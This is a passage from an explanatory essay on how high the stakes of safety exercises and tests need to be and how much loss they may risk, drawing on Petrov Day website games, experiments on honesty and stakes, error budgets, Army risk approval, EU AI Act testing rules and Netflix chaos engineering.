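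For 2024 the staff invited a game design from the first person who had clicked. More than 300 users opted in, and 12 of them played the main roles. Ten were generals on two opposing sides, each able to launch an attack that would take away the other side's front page. The other two played Petrov's part. Every hour they saw an unreliable count of incoming missiles and had ten minutes to report either an attack or an all-clear. In *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024) Raymond Arnold, one of the organizers, writes that the generals needed a legitimate reason to launch, or the reports would not have been interesting. He therefore used karma points to make launching attractive, and reduced the harm by limiting the outage to the 300 or so people who had opted in.

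No general launched, and both Petrovs reported an all-clear in every hour that counted. The generals had made the game easier by promising to tell the other side about any launch, after which one of the Petrovs stopped paying attention to the missile counts. Earlier, during a software failure, the same player had told a moderator to report an attack if the count was above a certain number. Pace later calculated that this instruction had about a 40 percent chance of producing a false alarm. He and Arnold didn't know about the instruction when they decided to ignore that hour because of the failure, so the players' perfect record was partly due to the failure.

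LessWrong's *Petrov Day* page, which collects the site's posts on the subject, lists no site-wide exercise after 2024. Its entries for the next two years are a user's *2025 Petrov day speech* (2025) and *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026), a revised text for ceremonies among friends.

An experiment outside both forums offered the strongest temptation. Jeffrey Ladish thought the button gave people little real incentive to attack, so on Petrov Day in 2021 he ran a different exercise in a Facebook group with about 1,600 members. He promised $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation and $100 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of AI. Any member could destroy one gift by posting a comment. The others then had 20 minutes to retaliate by destroying the second gift, which would leave both charities with nothing. If nobody retaliated, the surviving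 charity would get $300, so someone who cared only about malaria could triple that donation by destroying MIRI's.

Members launched ten attacks that day and withdrew nine of them, which Ladish allowed if they deleted the comment in time. Several times, someone retaliated and offered to withdraw if the first attacker did. One attack came within about ten seconds of taking effect. One member attacked both charities to extort more donations. Late in the evening, Alexandre Zani attacked MIRI, said it was bedtime, and promised MIRI $100, half of it from an employer's matching scheme, if nobody had retaliated by morning. Nobody retaliated, and the malaria charity got its $300.

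By comparison, the LessWrong and EA Forum organizers had handed out about 600 codes over three years, and only one person, who had been tricked, used a code to take down a site. Temptation probably explains part of the difference, but Ladish also hadn't selected his participants, and they could take back an attack. Even if only one member in 1,000 was inclined to attack, a group of 1,600 would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one attack.

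An attack also wasn't clearly wrong, because a successful one raised the two charities' combined gift from $200 to $300. Habryka and another member, Avi Norowitz, suggested choosing one charity at random and destroying its gift, since each would then receive $150 on average. People liked the idea, but nobody carried it out. The rule Ladish used to give people a reason to attack had also made attacking generous. A commenter proposed setting the survivor's gift between $100 and $200. At $150, attackers could still win an extra $50 for their favorite charity, but the two charities together would lose $50.

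## Whether people behave differently when more is at stake

The usual case for raising the stakes of an exercise rests on two premises:

1. People's behaviour changes with the stakes.
2. The stakes of an exercise are lower than those of the real case.

The conclusion is that people who behave well in the exercise may still behave badly in earnest.

The second premise usually holds for harm and temptation, but it may not hold for the penalty, since a slip that nobody would notice on an ordinary flight can count against a pilot on a check flight.

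The first premise is too weak to support the conclusion. If people behave better when more is at stake, then good behaviour in a low-stakes exercise is reassuring, because the real case should go at least as well. The argument works only if behaviour gets worse as the stakes rise, or if nobody knows which way it will change. The Petrov Day exercises don't show which way it changes, because they differed in too many ways besides the temptation. Economists have run cleaner tests that vary only the sum of money.

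The best support for the argument comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often turn down low offers, giving up money to punish unfairness.

For a long time, the amount at stake seemed to have little effect on whether people rejected low offers in ultimatum games. This was hard to test, partly because few proposers make low offers. They typically offer 40 to 50 percent, according to Gneezy's 2026 review, *Experimental methods*. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, used a design that produced many low offers. They ran it in northeast India, where incomes are low enough for a research budget to pay for very large stakes.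 Responders were less likely to reject the same percentage when the total was larger, and rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose.

The reason is probably that rejecting a low offer costs more when the stakes are higher. Turning down a tenth of the money costs $1 when the total is $10 and $1,000 when it is $10,000. Similarly, a clerk who refuses a $50 bribe on principle may accept one of $50,000. None of the earlier experiments had used stakes high enough to show this effect, so anyone who looked only at them would have concluded that stakes made no difference.

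Proposers in the same game hardly react to the stakes. Gneezy cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay, which found no strong evidence that proposers offer a smaller share when the total is large. So even within one game, the effect of stakes depends on which decision the researcher studies.

### Honesty and the size of the temptation

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether larger sums make people less honest, and so more likely to keep a lost wallet, using 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant handed each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office, said he had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's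 email address. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45.

Employees contacted the owner 40 percent of the time when a wallet held no money and 51 percent of the time when it held some. They contacted owners more often about wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the US, the UK and Poland, researchers also tested wallets holding $94.15. In those three countries, the rate was 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with $94.15.

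When the team collected some of the wallets, more than 98 percent of the money was still there, so the employees weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest. Surveys gave no sign that people expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet. Cohn and colleagues think that the employees cared about the owner and didn't want to see themselves as thieves. Wallets with money and a key, which is worthless to anyone but its owner, came back 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with money alone. People surveyed also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

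The hotel manager who puts more cash under the bed to make her test harder may therefore make it easier. But the extra money in these wallets increased the owner's loss as well as the temptation, and it made doing nothing feel like theft. An employee who never writes to the owner of an empty wallet has gained almost nothing and may just be busy or forgetful, so the $0 wallets mostly measured helpfulness. Only the wallets with money were much of a test of honesty. This difference may explain part of the rise from 40 to 51 percent, but it can't explain all of the effect, because the rate rose again between $13.45 and $94.15.

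Another kind of experiment measures lying alone, with no owner involved. Participants roll a die or flip a coin in private and report the result, and the researcher pays more for some results than for others. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but more high-paying results than chance would produce suggest that some people in the group did. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), combined 429 such experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average expected from honest reporting and 1 means that everybody claims the top prize, the average report was 0.234. With a coin, that would correspond to about 62 percent of people claiming the winning side.

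The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and the amount of lying hardly changed across that range. Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues, in *High stakes*, also found that cheating changed little in a large online sample when the stakes rose 500-fold. Participants who had resisted cheating for high stakes then gave a smaller share of their earnings to charity, which a test that ended with the die roll would not have shown. The newest replication, *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026), tested a broader group of people in the UK than the usual students, and again the stakes made no difference.

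These experiments are somewhat reassuring for anyone testing honesty, since people in them seem to resist a moderate temptation about as often as a small one. But $50 is small compared with what a corrupt employee could steal, and in the earlier ultimatum experiments, raising the stakes had also seemed to make little difference.

### Whether anyone can find out

A participant may also doubt that the die roll is private. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, suspected that larger prizes make people worry more about being exposed, and that this worry hides the effect of the greater temptation to lie. They ran two main games with students in San Diego. In the die game, participants rolled a die in private and won a prize if they reported a five. In the mind game, they first thought of a number, then rolled the die, and won if they said the two matched. A hidden camera could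 reveal a lie in the die game but not in the mind game, because it can't show which number a person had in mind.

In a third version of the mind game, participants who claimed a match took a prize that would otherwise have gone to another player. The table gives the percentage who claimed the prize, with 75 people in each cell. If everyone reported honestly, the figure would be about 17 percent in every cell.

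| Prize | Die game | Mind game | Mind game with a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| $5 | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| $20 | 33% | 41% | 49% |
| $50 | 23% | 49% | 49% |

The size of the prize had no statistically significant effect on lying in the die game, but in both mind games people lied more as the prize grew. One person in six had really won, so some claims were honest. If all the real winners claimed the prize and a share *q* of the losers lied, the share of people who claimed it is 1/6 + (5/6)*q*. At $50, this makes *q* about 8 percent in the die game and 39 percent in the mind game.

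Kajackaite and Gneezy explain the difference with a simple model. A person lies if

gain − *C* − *γf* > 0,

where *C* is that person's own moral cost of lying, *f* is the fear of exposure, and *γ* is how much that fear weighs on them. The moral cost stays the same whatever the prize, while the fear grows with both the prize and the chance of getting caught. If the fear grows faster than the prize, a bigger prize can even make people more honest. In the mind game the chance of getting caught is zero, which leaves only the gain and the moral cost. Someone whose moral cost is worth $10 will then tell the truth for $5 and lie for $20.

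The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The groups were small, and in the basic mind game fewer people claimed the prize at $20 than at $5. Kajackaite and Gneezy also point to an earlier experiment in which Germans tossed a coin at home and reported the result by telephone. There was very little cheating, even though nobody could have checked. A larger study, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, may help. An ethics board in San Diego approved it in March 2026, and its planned sample is 1,250.

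Cohn and colleagues checked whether security cameras, other people in the room or, in the US, state laws on lost property explained why employees returned fuller wallets more often. None did, so the risk of detection didn't seem to matter much. But every employee had taken the wallet from a stranger who could have remembered the handover, so none was as safe from exposure as a player in the mind game.

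Concern for a victim doesn't reliably keep people from lying either. In *Externalities, stakes, and lying* (Gneezy and Kajackaite, 2020), participants knew that the experimenter could later see whether they had lied. They lied less when the lie cost another player money, but this difference disappeared when the stakes were five times as high.

Because people fear exposure, a bigger bribe can weaken a red team's test. A clerk offered $500 for a password may be tempted, but one offered $1 million will probably suspect a trap. If the clerk refuses the million, the red team can't tell whether the clerk was honest or just cautious.

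Visibility also complicates an experiment about building trust. *Rewards of Risky Interdependence in Same- and Cross-Race Interactions* (Knox, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, describes an experiment in which 578 students played a game in pairs after a few tasks that helped them get to know each other. In each of 15 rounds, each player chose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, they got $7 each if both cooperated and $3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $10 and the other got nothing.

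About half the pairs played a "risky" game, in which one round would pay real money and the players saw each other's choices. The others played a "safe" game with imaginary money and secret choices. In the risky game, 94 percent of players cooperated in every round, compared with 71 percent in the safe one. Afterwards, players rated their trust in their partner at 5.7 out of 7 if they had played the risky game and 4.5 if they had played the safe one. In two of the three studies, the pairs then negotiated a business deal, and those who had played the risky game still reported more trust.

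The experiment can't show that the money mattered, because the risky game differed from the safe one in both money and visibility. Knox thinks visibility was probably more important. In some sessions, betraying a cooperative partner paid only $1 extra instead of $3, and this made no difference to the results. The temptation was also very small, since players believed they would be paid for one randomly chosen round, making a $3 gain in any round worth 20 cents on average. The experimenters kept last-round choices secret even in the risky game, but by then the players had spent 14 rounds building a reputation with each other.

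It's also unclear whether the players were right to trust each other more. Knox suggests that they credited their partners' character for behaviour that the situation had produced. All players had read a tutorial on the benefits of cooperating, and nearly everyone in the risky game cooperated throughout, so a partner's cooperation did little to set them apart from anyone else. An exercise can therefore increase trust without giving people much evidence that it's deserved. Knox also warns that the method could backfire where people are less inclined to trust strangers, because they might defect more often. In the risky game, no player whose partner had defected even once reported complete trust afterwards.

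### When people try too hard

Reliability is a different problem, because people can want to do well and still fail. Gneezy describes an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2009), who offered low, moderate and very high payments for good performance. Very high payments could make people do worse at tasks that needed memory, creativity or fine motor control.

Psychologists have two main explanations for choking under pressure. People may start to pay conscious attention to movements they normally make without thinking, and that attention disrupts the movements. Or they may become so agitated that they can't concentrate. Both would apply to a nurse who has put in a thousand drips and now has to put one in while the patient is dying.

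Very low stakes can hurt performance too. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), people who received a small payment for answering IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing. Larger payments led to better performance than small ones. Gneezy suggests that a small payment can lead people to think the task isn't important.

Together, these results suggest that performance can rise with the stakes and then fall. A control-room operator who finds a drill boring may do better in a minor emergency and worse in a catastrophe, so a mediocre drill result could underestimate or overestimate how they would perform in a real event. This example extrapolates from money to danger, and we shouldn't expect performance to peak at the same point for both.

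A group can also fail because each member tries harder, as when volunteers hoping to earn the £5 bonus jammed the airliner's exit. Testing them one at a time would have shown only that the bonus made them faster.

### What people say they would do

A tabletop exercise depends on people knowing what they would do. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when they have something to lose. This bias is one reason to doubt a manager who says during an exercise that he would shut down the production line at the first sign of a leak.

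Economists have tested this with the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Some studies find that people are less generous with real money than with imaginary money, and others find no difference. Gneezy concludes that in games like this, real payment has a fairly small effect in the expected direction at the sums laboratories normally pay. A meta-analysis by Engel (2011), which covered stakes from nothing to $130, found that people give away a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger.

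Raising the stakes can change how much people's choices vary, even if the average changes little. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) compared real and imaginary money among 1,195 people online. The researchers expected real money to make the answers more alike, but answers clustered around an equal split when the money was imaginary. A second round with 308 people and £5 had the same result. In a safety exercise, the spread can matter more than the average because one dishonest clerk may be enough to let an intruder in, and the exercise won't reveal who that clerk is if everyone gives the respectable answer.

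The gap between real and hypothetical choices can also grow with the stakes. Holt and Laury (2002) asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries, first with prizes under $4 and then with prizes up to 90 times as large. People became much more cautious as the prizes grew when the money was real, but larger prizes made little difference when it was imaginary. Writing $10 million on the scenario card in a tabletop exercise therefore can't reproduce the pressure of a real $10 million decision.

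People sometimes behave better than they imagine they would. Knox had 423 other students imagine the Waterloo game without playing it. Those who imagined the risky version predicted that they would cooperate in 76 percent of rounds, but the people who played it cooperated in 99 percent. The students who imagined the game also expected the risky version to produce hardly any more trust than the safe one.

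Predictions about other people can go wrong in the same way. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to guess how many Americans would return each kind of wallet and promised a bonus for accuracy. On average, they expected 73 percent for the empty wallet and 55 percent for the one with $94.15, but people actually returned the wallet with money more often. The 279 leading academic economists who also guessed did somewhat better, with 69 and 66 percent, but still didn't foresee the increase. Exercise designers probably share these intuitions and shouldn't rely on them to decide how much temptation is enough.

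### Finding the floor with pilot tests

A designer can estimate the lowest stakes at which a new exercise is informative by running a small version at several levels of stakes. She can't look this up, because the same increase in money can make people more honest, less honest or neither.

Suppose the hotel manager works for a large chain. She could leave $20, $100 or $500 in each wallet, chosen at random. Each cleaner should find only one wallet, because a second would look suspicious. She should also vary how easily the cleaner could get caught. In half the rooms, the guest might still be staying at the hotel and would soon miss the money, while in the other half he might have checked out days ago and have no idea where he lost it. If she changed only the sum, she might get the same result as the die game and conclude that money doesn't matter, when it matters a good deal to cleaners who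 feel safe.

If cleaners steal more often when the sum is larger, the $20 test makes them look more honest than they would be with more money at stake. If they steal less often, a good result at $20 is reassuring, provided the test still measures honesty and not whether cleaners bother to hand things in. If the rate stays the same, the cheapest version of the test is enough for any sum up to $500.

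Behaviour at the floor doesn't have to match behaviour in the real case. If thefts reliably double between $20 and $500, the manager can run the $20 test and double the result. The $20 test is below the floor only if its result doesn't help her predict what happens at $500, as when nobody would take $20 no matter how many people at the hotel would take $500.

Most organisations will struggle to find enough people to test whether higher stakes change behaviour. Kajackaite and Gneezy needed 75 participants in each group to have a good chance of detecting any lying, if 30 percent claimed a prize that only 17 percent should have won. The experiment planned in 2026 has 250 in each group and is likely to detect a difference between groups only if it is at least about 12 percentage points. If 5 percent of cleaners steal $20 and 10 percent steal $500, the manager would need more than 400 cleaners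 at each level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If she tested 20 cleaners and none of them stole, she still couldn't rule out that 14 percent of such cleaners would steal.

A small organisation could run its pilot on a larger group elsewhere, such as the staff of several hotels, and use the result to choose the stakes for its own test. It would have to assume that its own staff respond to money roughly the same way.

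The pilot also can't match the largest real temptations. A bank can afford to leave out $500 to see what its clerks do, but not $5 million. It has to guess how they would behave above the highest amount it has tested. That guess could be wrong even if behavior hasn't changed so far, since rejections in the ultimatum game held steady through several increases in stakes before they fell sharply.

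## How much loss an exercise may risk

A pilot test can show how high the stakes must be for an exercise to be informative, but it can't show whether running the exercise at those stakes is worth the risk. To decide that, the organisers have to compare what they expect to learn with what they might lose.

After the button took down LessWrong's front page in 2020, a commenter used the risk Pace had accepted to infer how much he valued the exercise. Pace had thought the risk was 20 percent, so the commenter concluded that he must have valued the exercise at more than a fifth of the value of a day of the site.

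This leaves out the cost of running the exercise, which can be larger than the expected damage. One user put the damage from an outage at $300, so with the one-in-three failure rate up to 2021, the expected damage was $100 per exercise. An organiser replied that the exercise took one or two weeks of someone's time and ought to create $10,000 of value to justify that.

### The break-even point

Let *V* be the value of what an exercise teaches, *c* the cost of running it, *p* the chance that it fails and *L* the loss if it does. On average, failure costs *p* times *L*, so the exercise is worth running if

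*V* > *c* + *pL*.

Solving for *L* gives the loss ceiling:

*L*\* = (*V* − *c*) / *p*.

Suppose a bank's backup system has a 10 percent chance of being broken without anyone knowing. The main system has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, and if it fails while the backup is broken, the outage costs £20 million. To check the backup, engineers can switch off the main system and see whether the backup takes over. If it doesn't, they switch the main system back on and repair the backup.

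In its first year, the test is worth 10 percent × 5 percent × £20 million, or £100,000, and it costs £10,000 to run. It does damage only if the backup is broken, so *p*, the probability of damage, is 10 percent. The ceiling on the loss is therefore (£100,000 − £10,000) / 0.1 = £900,000.

| Version of the test | Average loss if the backup is broken | Expected cost, including £10,000 to run it | Expected gain |
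|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers stop it at a loss of £200,000 | £200,000 | £30,000 | £70,000 |
| Engineers stop it at the ceiling | £900,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| They try to stop it at £200,000, but the stop fails one time in 20 and the full outage follows | £1.19 million | £129,000 | −£29,000 |
| Nothing prevents the full outage | £20 million | £2.01 million | −£1.91 million |

The £200,000 version is a good test only if the engineers can reliably stop it. The bank breaks even if the stop fails about 3.5 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the stop fails no more often than that, the engineers would need more than 80 successful trials in a row, preferably on equipment that no customer uses.

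For accidents that have nothing to do with the question, such as an engineer tripping over a cable, the formula allows a larger loss when failure is less likely. For this bank, a lower chance of failure reduces the allowable loss, because the fault that would make the test go wrong is also the reason for running it. If the backup had only a 2 percent chance of being broken, the test would be worth £20,000 and the ceiling would fall to £500,000. At 1 percent, the test would be worth no more than its running costs, and the bank should risk nothing.

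The test's first-year ceiling can't exceed £1 million, which is 5 percent of £20 million, however cheap the test is to run. It makes no sense to cause a disaster today to avoid a 5 percent chance of the same disaster this year. If the fault would otherwise stay hidden for five years, the main system has about a 23 percent chance of failing at least once in that time. That raises the ceiling to about £4.4 million, but the full outage would still be far too expensive.

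The value of the test also depends on what the bank would do without it. If nobody would repair a broken backup, the test is worth nothing. If the bank could install a new backup for £60,000 without testing the old one, the test can save at most £60,000, and the ceiling drops to £500,000.

### What an average leaves out

A test can look worthwhile on average even if it carries a tiny chance of ruin. Suppose another test is also worth £100,000 and costs £10,000 to run, but has a one-in-10,000 chance of an unrelated accident. Its ceiling is £900 million, which might be more than the whole bank is worth. A bank that ran 1,000 such tests would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one such accident, and if the accident bankrupted it, it couldn't run more tests to make up the loss.

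Irreversible harm raises a similar problem. One LessWrong user suggested that people who wanted real stakes should have the button permanently delete the site, along with every copy of its code and data. After a day's outage, the organisers can conclude that they misjudged the risk and do better next year, but after deletion they would have no site left on which to try again. A death is worse still, because no later gain can compensate the person who died.

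The probabilities may also be little more than guesses. If the value of an exercise stays the same, halving *p* roughly doubles the loss that seems acceptable. Pace halved his forecast after one quiet year, and then the page went down. Even a long record is weaker evidence than people expect. A procedure that fails 11 percent of the time would still produce Hawaii's 26 clean runs about one time in 20.

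Lastly, the formula adds up everyone's gains and losses without regard to who gets which. If the invented bank's test fails on a Saturday, its customers can't pay by card, but they at least get a safer bank afterwards. A café owner who banks elsewhere but loses a day's sales gets nothing in return, and she never agreed to help. The bank might not count her loss, since it doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

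The calculation is still useful despite these objections, because an exercise that fails it is a bad idea even on generous assumptions. Even if an exercise passes, it needs limits that don't depend on an accurate estimate of *p*, and someone has to consult the people who could get hurt.

An exercise also needs a reason for every risk it keeps. An old rule in US Army guidance is never to accept an unnecessary risk, meaning one that a leader could remove and still accomplish the mission. The New York fire drill broke that rule by using a person where a mannequin would have worked.

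### A budget for failures

Software companies can limit losses without predicting each one. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) explains how Google's engineers do this. A team sets a target for how well its service must work for users. The amount of failure the target allows is the error budget, which the team is free to use. For example, a service with a 99.9 percent target can be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month.

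According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a guide to site reliability engineering, a team may use its error budget for anything it likes as long as it doesn't exceed it. It can stretch the budget by trying a change on 1 percent of users first. If the team measures the budget in failed requests, a change that completely breaks the service for those users would take 72 hours to use as much of the budget as a total outage uses in 43 minutes.

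The budget needs consequences to work as a limit. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets them out for a made-up online game. If the game has used more than its budget over the past four weeks, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes. A single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget, or about eight minutes of total downtime, requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the numbers, the chief technology officer decides.

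Suppose an outage costs the invented bank £20,000 a minute. The £200,000 limit then allows a ten-minute outage, and the £900,000 ceiling allows 45 minutes. With a 99.9 percent target, a test at the ceiling would exceed the month's outage budget even if nothing else went wrong. The ten-minute test would fit unless real faults had already used up most of that budget. In that case the engineers should wait, even though the formula's answer would not change.

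An error budget works well for many small losses and unknown probabilities. It works less well for rare disasters because it counts only minutes, so ten minutes without card payments count the same as ten minutes in which the bank loses its customers' records. A bank would need a separate rule that no test may put the only copy of anything at risk.

An error budget does not determine whether the losses are fair. O'Reilly leaves the choice of target to the business, but the users experience the downtime. Thurgood lets a team keep working on new features if load tests or hired attackers used up the budget. That is reasonable if only the testers saw errors, but players cut off by a test lose as much as they would in any other outage.

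### Who may accept the risk

The people who run an exercise usually want it to go ahead, so they are poorly placed to decide alone how much it may risk. The US Army deals with this by having leaders rate the risk that remains after precautions and requiring more senior approval for higher ratings.

At one base, the U.S. Army's *Command Policy No. 4, Risk Management (RM) Procedures and Risk Acceptance Guidance* lets directors and supervisors accept risks up to "moderate", but only the senior commander may accept an "extremely high" risk. At U.S. Army Garrison Fort Huachuca in Arizona, the garrison commander can accept low, medium and high risks. The policy there calls for decisions at the lowest appropriate level, taking into account who owns the resources needed to correct the hazard in time. A supervisor who can't afford a safer training site can only cancel the exercise or accept the danger,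 but a commander may be able to pay for the site.

A rule like this could also apply to changes made on the spot. If someone senior had approved only the smoke barrel for the New York drill, the instructor would have had no authority to light a mattress instead. The invented bank could let its head of operations approve a test with a £200,000 limit but require the board's approval for anything larger.

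A senior person's approval doesn't make the rating accurate, however. The Griffon's *Enhance Decision Making*, an article in an Army Reserve magazine, warns that the residual rating is valid only if the troops carry out the precautions. Similarly, a director at the bank who approves a £200,000 risk has approved a much larger one if nobody has checked that the engineers can stop the exercise by switching the main system back on.

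The ratings may also stop being useful for large operations. An article from the U.S. Army argues that the method works for anything from a single soldier to a company, but not for larger units. Its example is a division crossing a river under attack, where enemy artillery is frequent and catastrophic. The risk is rated extremely high at first, and precautions lower it only to high. If every plan gets much the same rating, commanders will learn little from it.

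A senior officer or a website's managers can accept responsibility for a loss, but they can't consent to it for everyone who would suffer it. In *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), an organiser at the EA Forum wrote that if someone had taken the site down, the organisers would have shared the responsibility. That is honest, but the readers who would have lost the site hadn't agreed to the risk.

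### Consent and harm that can be undone

The people who take a test may not be the ones who would bear the loss if it failed. The hotel manager, for example, can accept the loss of $100 on the hotel's behalf without telling the cleaner anything. Whether the manager may deceive the cleaner is a separate question. The simplest way to protect third parties is therefore to risk only what the organisers own.

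When that isn't possible, organisers can ask the people at risk. The invented bank could start with employees who volunteer their own accounts. It can't ask every customer, let alone every café, but it can promise in advance to pay for lost sales. The promise makes the organisers count a loss they might otherwise ignore, but it doesn't replace consent where money can't repair the harm.

European law now requires both consent and reversibility for some tests of AI. Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world testing of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before they go on the market. The company must get its testing plan approved by the national regulator. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence. A test may last six months and can be extended once, for another six.

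The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires the company to explain the test clearly to participants and get their informed consent before it begins. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For example, an employer testing the ranking software has to be able to throw out the ranking and judge the applicants again.

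The one exception to consent is that police may test a system on people without asking them if asking would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on those people, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. In the formula, the loss ceiling for a person who hasn't agreed is therefore zero, however valuable the test.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must limit the harm at once, suspend the test until it can do so, or end the test. The company is also liable under EU and national law for any damage the test causes. Liability has the same effect as the bank's promise to the cafés, provided the injured person can prove the damage and the company can pay.

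Article 60 protects bystanders less well than participants. The Act requires consent from "subjects", defined as people who take part in the test. Someone who never applied through the trial software but lost a job to an applicant it favoured wouldn't count as a subject. Reversibility helps such people only if someone notices the error before the new employee has signed a contract.

Article 60 of the AI Act has applied only since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. About a week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't postpone Article 60, but extended it to products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. On a plain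 reading, in December 2026 a company needs approval to test hiring software on real applicants before release, but a company that releases the software without such a test doesn't yet have to meet the main duties.

The same regulation added Article 60a to the EU AI Act, which lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including cars, aircraft, trains and machinery. The states must apply most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but they don't have to require that the AI's decisions be reversible, probably because a car's decision to brake too late can't be undone. Instead, they must ensure "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a much vaguer limit.

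Companies can also run real-world tests inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme for trying out an AI system under an authority's supervision. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on November 10, 2026, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind them. Member states have until August 2, 2027 to set up their sandboxes.

Article 60 doesn't cover every dangerous test of AI. Whether it applies depends on what a system is for, so a developer testing whether a general-purpose model can break into computers will usually fall outside it. If the model attacks someone's computer by mistake, the owner hasn't agreed to the test and can't count on Article 60 for protection.

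### When the floor lies above the ceiling

Sometimes even the lowest stakes that would make an exercise informative are too high to justify. Suppose the invented bank's backup works on quiet nights and fails only under the load of a busy Monday. If switching off the main system on a Monday would cost £3 million before the engineers could restore it, the loss would be more than three times the test's £900,000 ceiling.

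The engineers can first try to limit the loss, for example by practising the switch back until it takes a few minutes. They also have to check that the safer test still shows what they need to know. Moving the test to Sunday night, for instance, would bring the loss under the ceiling, but it would also remove the load that causes the fault.

The engineers could also keep the conditions that matter and remove the harm. A backup system has no beliefs, so they needn't convince it that anything is at stake. They can send it a copy of Monday's payments while the main system handles the real ones. To test the night staff, the engineers could let them believe a real outage has begun, though the staff may resent this when they find out.

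If neither works, the bank can raise the stakes in steps, starting with 1 percent of its customers. A serious fault may then show up while the loss is still small. Each successful step also makes it less likely that a fault remains, so there is less reason to keep looking for one. The bank may therefore have good reason to stop before it reaches a full Monday.

The last option is not to run the exercise. The bank still has to decide what to do about its backup, and it should assume a 10 percent chance that the backup is broken. On these figures, buying a new one for £60,000 is better than relying on the existing one untested. Similarly, an airline that can't frighten passengers in a drill can still fit wider exits.

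The bank should be wary of running the quiet Sunday test just to have something to show. If the backup passes, managers may record it as tested and drop the plan to replace it. They would then be worse off than if they had run no test and remembered that they didn't know whether the backup would work.

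## Limiting the damage when the test runs on working systems

A backup that fails only under heavy load will pass a test run when few people are using the system. Some organisations therefore test systems while customers are using them, and limit how many people a failure can affect and how long it can last. In one version of this, called chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break part of a running service to find out whether the rest keeps working.

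Netflix has run tests on its working systems for years. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) explains that the streaming service is too big for its engineers to build a second one to experiment on. The paper argues that even a full copy would differ from the original, because simulated customers don't behave quite like real ones and the copy may lack a configuration error that the real system has.

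They describe two failures at Netflix. In one, an overloaded server responded more and more slowly, and a program that depended on it kept queuing requests until it ran out of memory. In the other, a cache, which keeps recent answers to save time, stored a temporary error message and returned it to other programs that made the same request. Both failures came from interactions between programs, so an engineer testing each program separately could have missed them.

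There are still strong reasons to test on a copy. A crash there doesn't affect customers, so engineers can cause it repeatedly and try faults that would be too risky to cause on the real system. They can also practise stopping the test. The invented bank would need more than 80 successful trials before it could rely on its stop, and those trials shouldn't disrupt customers' service. Each fault found on the copy also leaves one fewer to discover in a live test.

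In *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of Google's disaster tests, Krishnan (2012) says that a sandbox (an isolated environment) can help contain a test that nobody has tried before. However, its settings may differ a good deal from those of the working system. That suggests testing in the sandbox first and using the live system only for what the sandbox can't show.

*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the literature on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that deal with experiments on systems in use, although this is one of the method's main principles. This doesn't show how many companies run such experiments, since some may do so without writing about it.

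### Breaking part of Netflix on purpose

The *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method last updated in 2019, recommends treating each test as an experiment with a prediction and a control group. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small Netflix service that records where each viewer stopped watching a film. The engineers want to know whether people can still watch films when that service fails.

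The engineers running the test start by choosing a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many videos start playing each second, which follows much the same pattern every day. Processor load would be a worse choice, because it can be high without any viewer noticing.

Then they predict that if the bookmark service fails, films will start from the beginning instead of where the viewer left off, and just as many videos will start as before.

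Next, the testing platform picks 1 percent of active users at random to experience the fault and another 1 percent as a control group. In the example, 180 servers handle requests from viewers' devices. The platform sets up two new clusters of two servers each and sends each group's requests to its own cluster. Because both groups use new, small clusters, any difference between them should come from the fault. Every request from the first group carries a label that makes calls to the bookmark service return an error.

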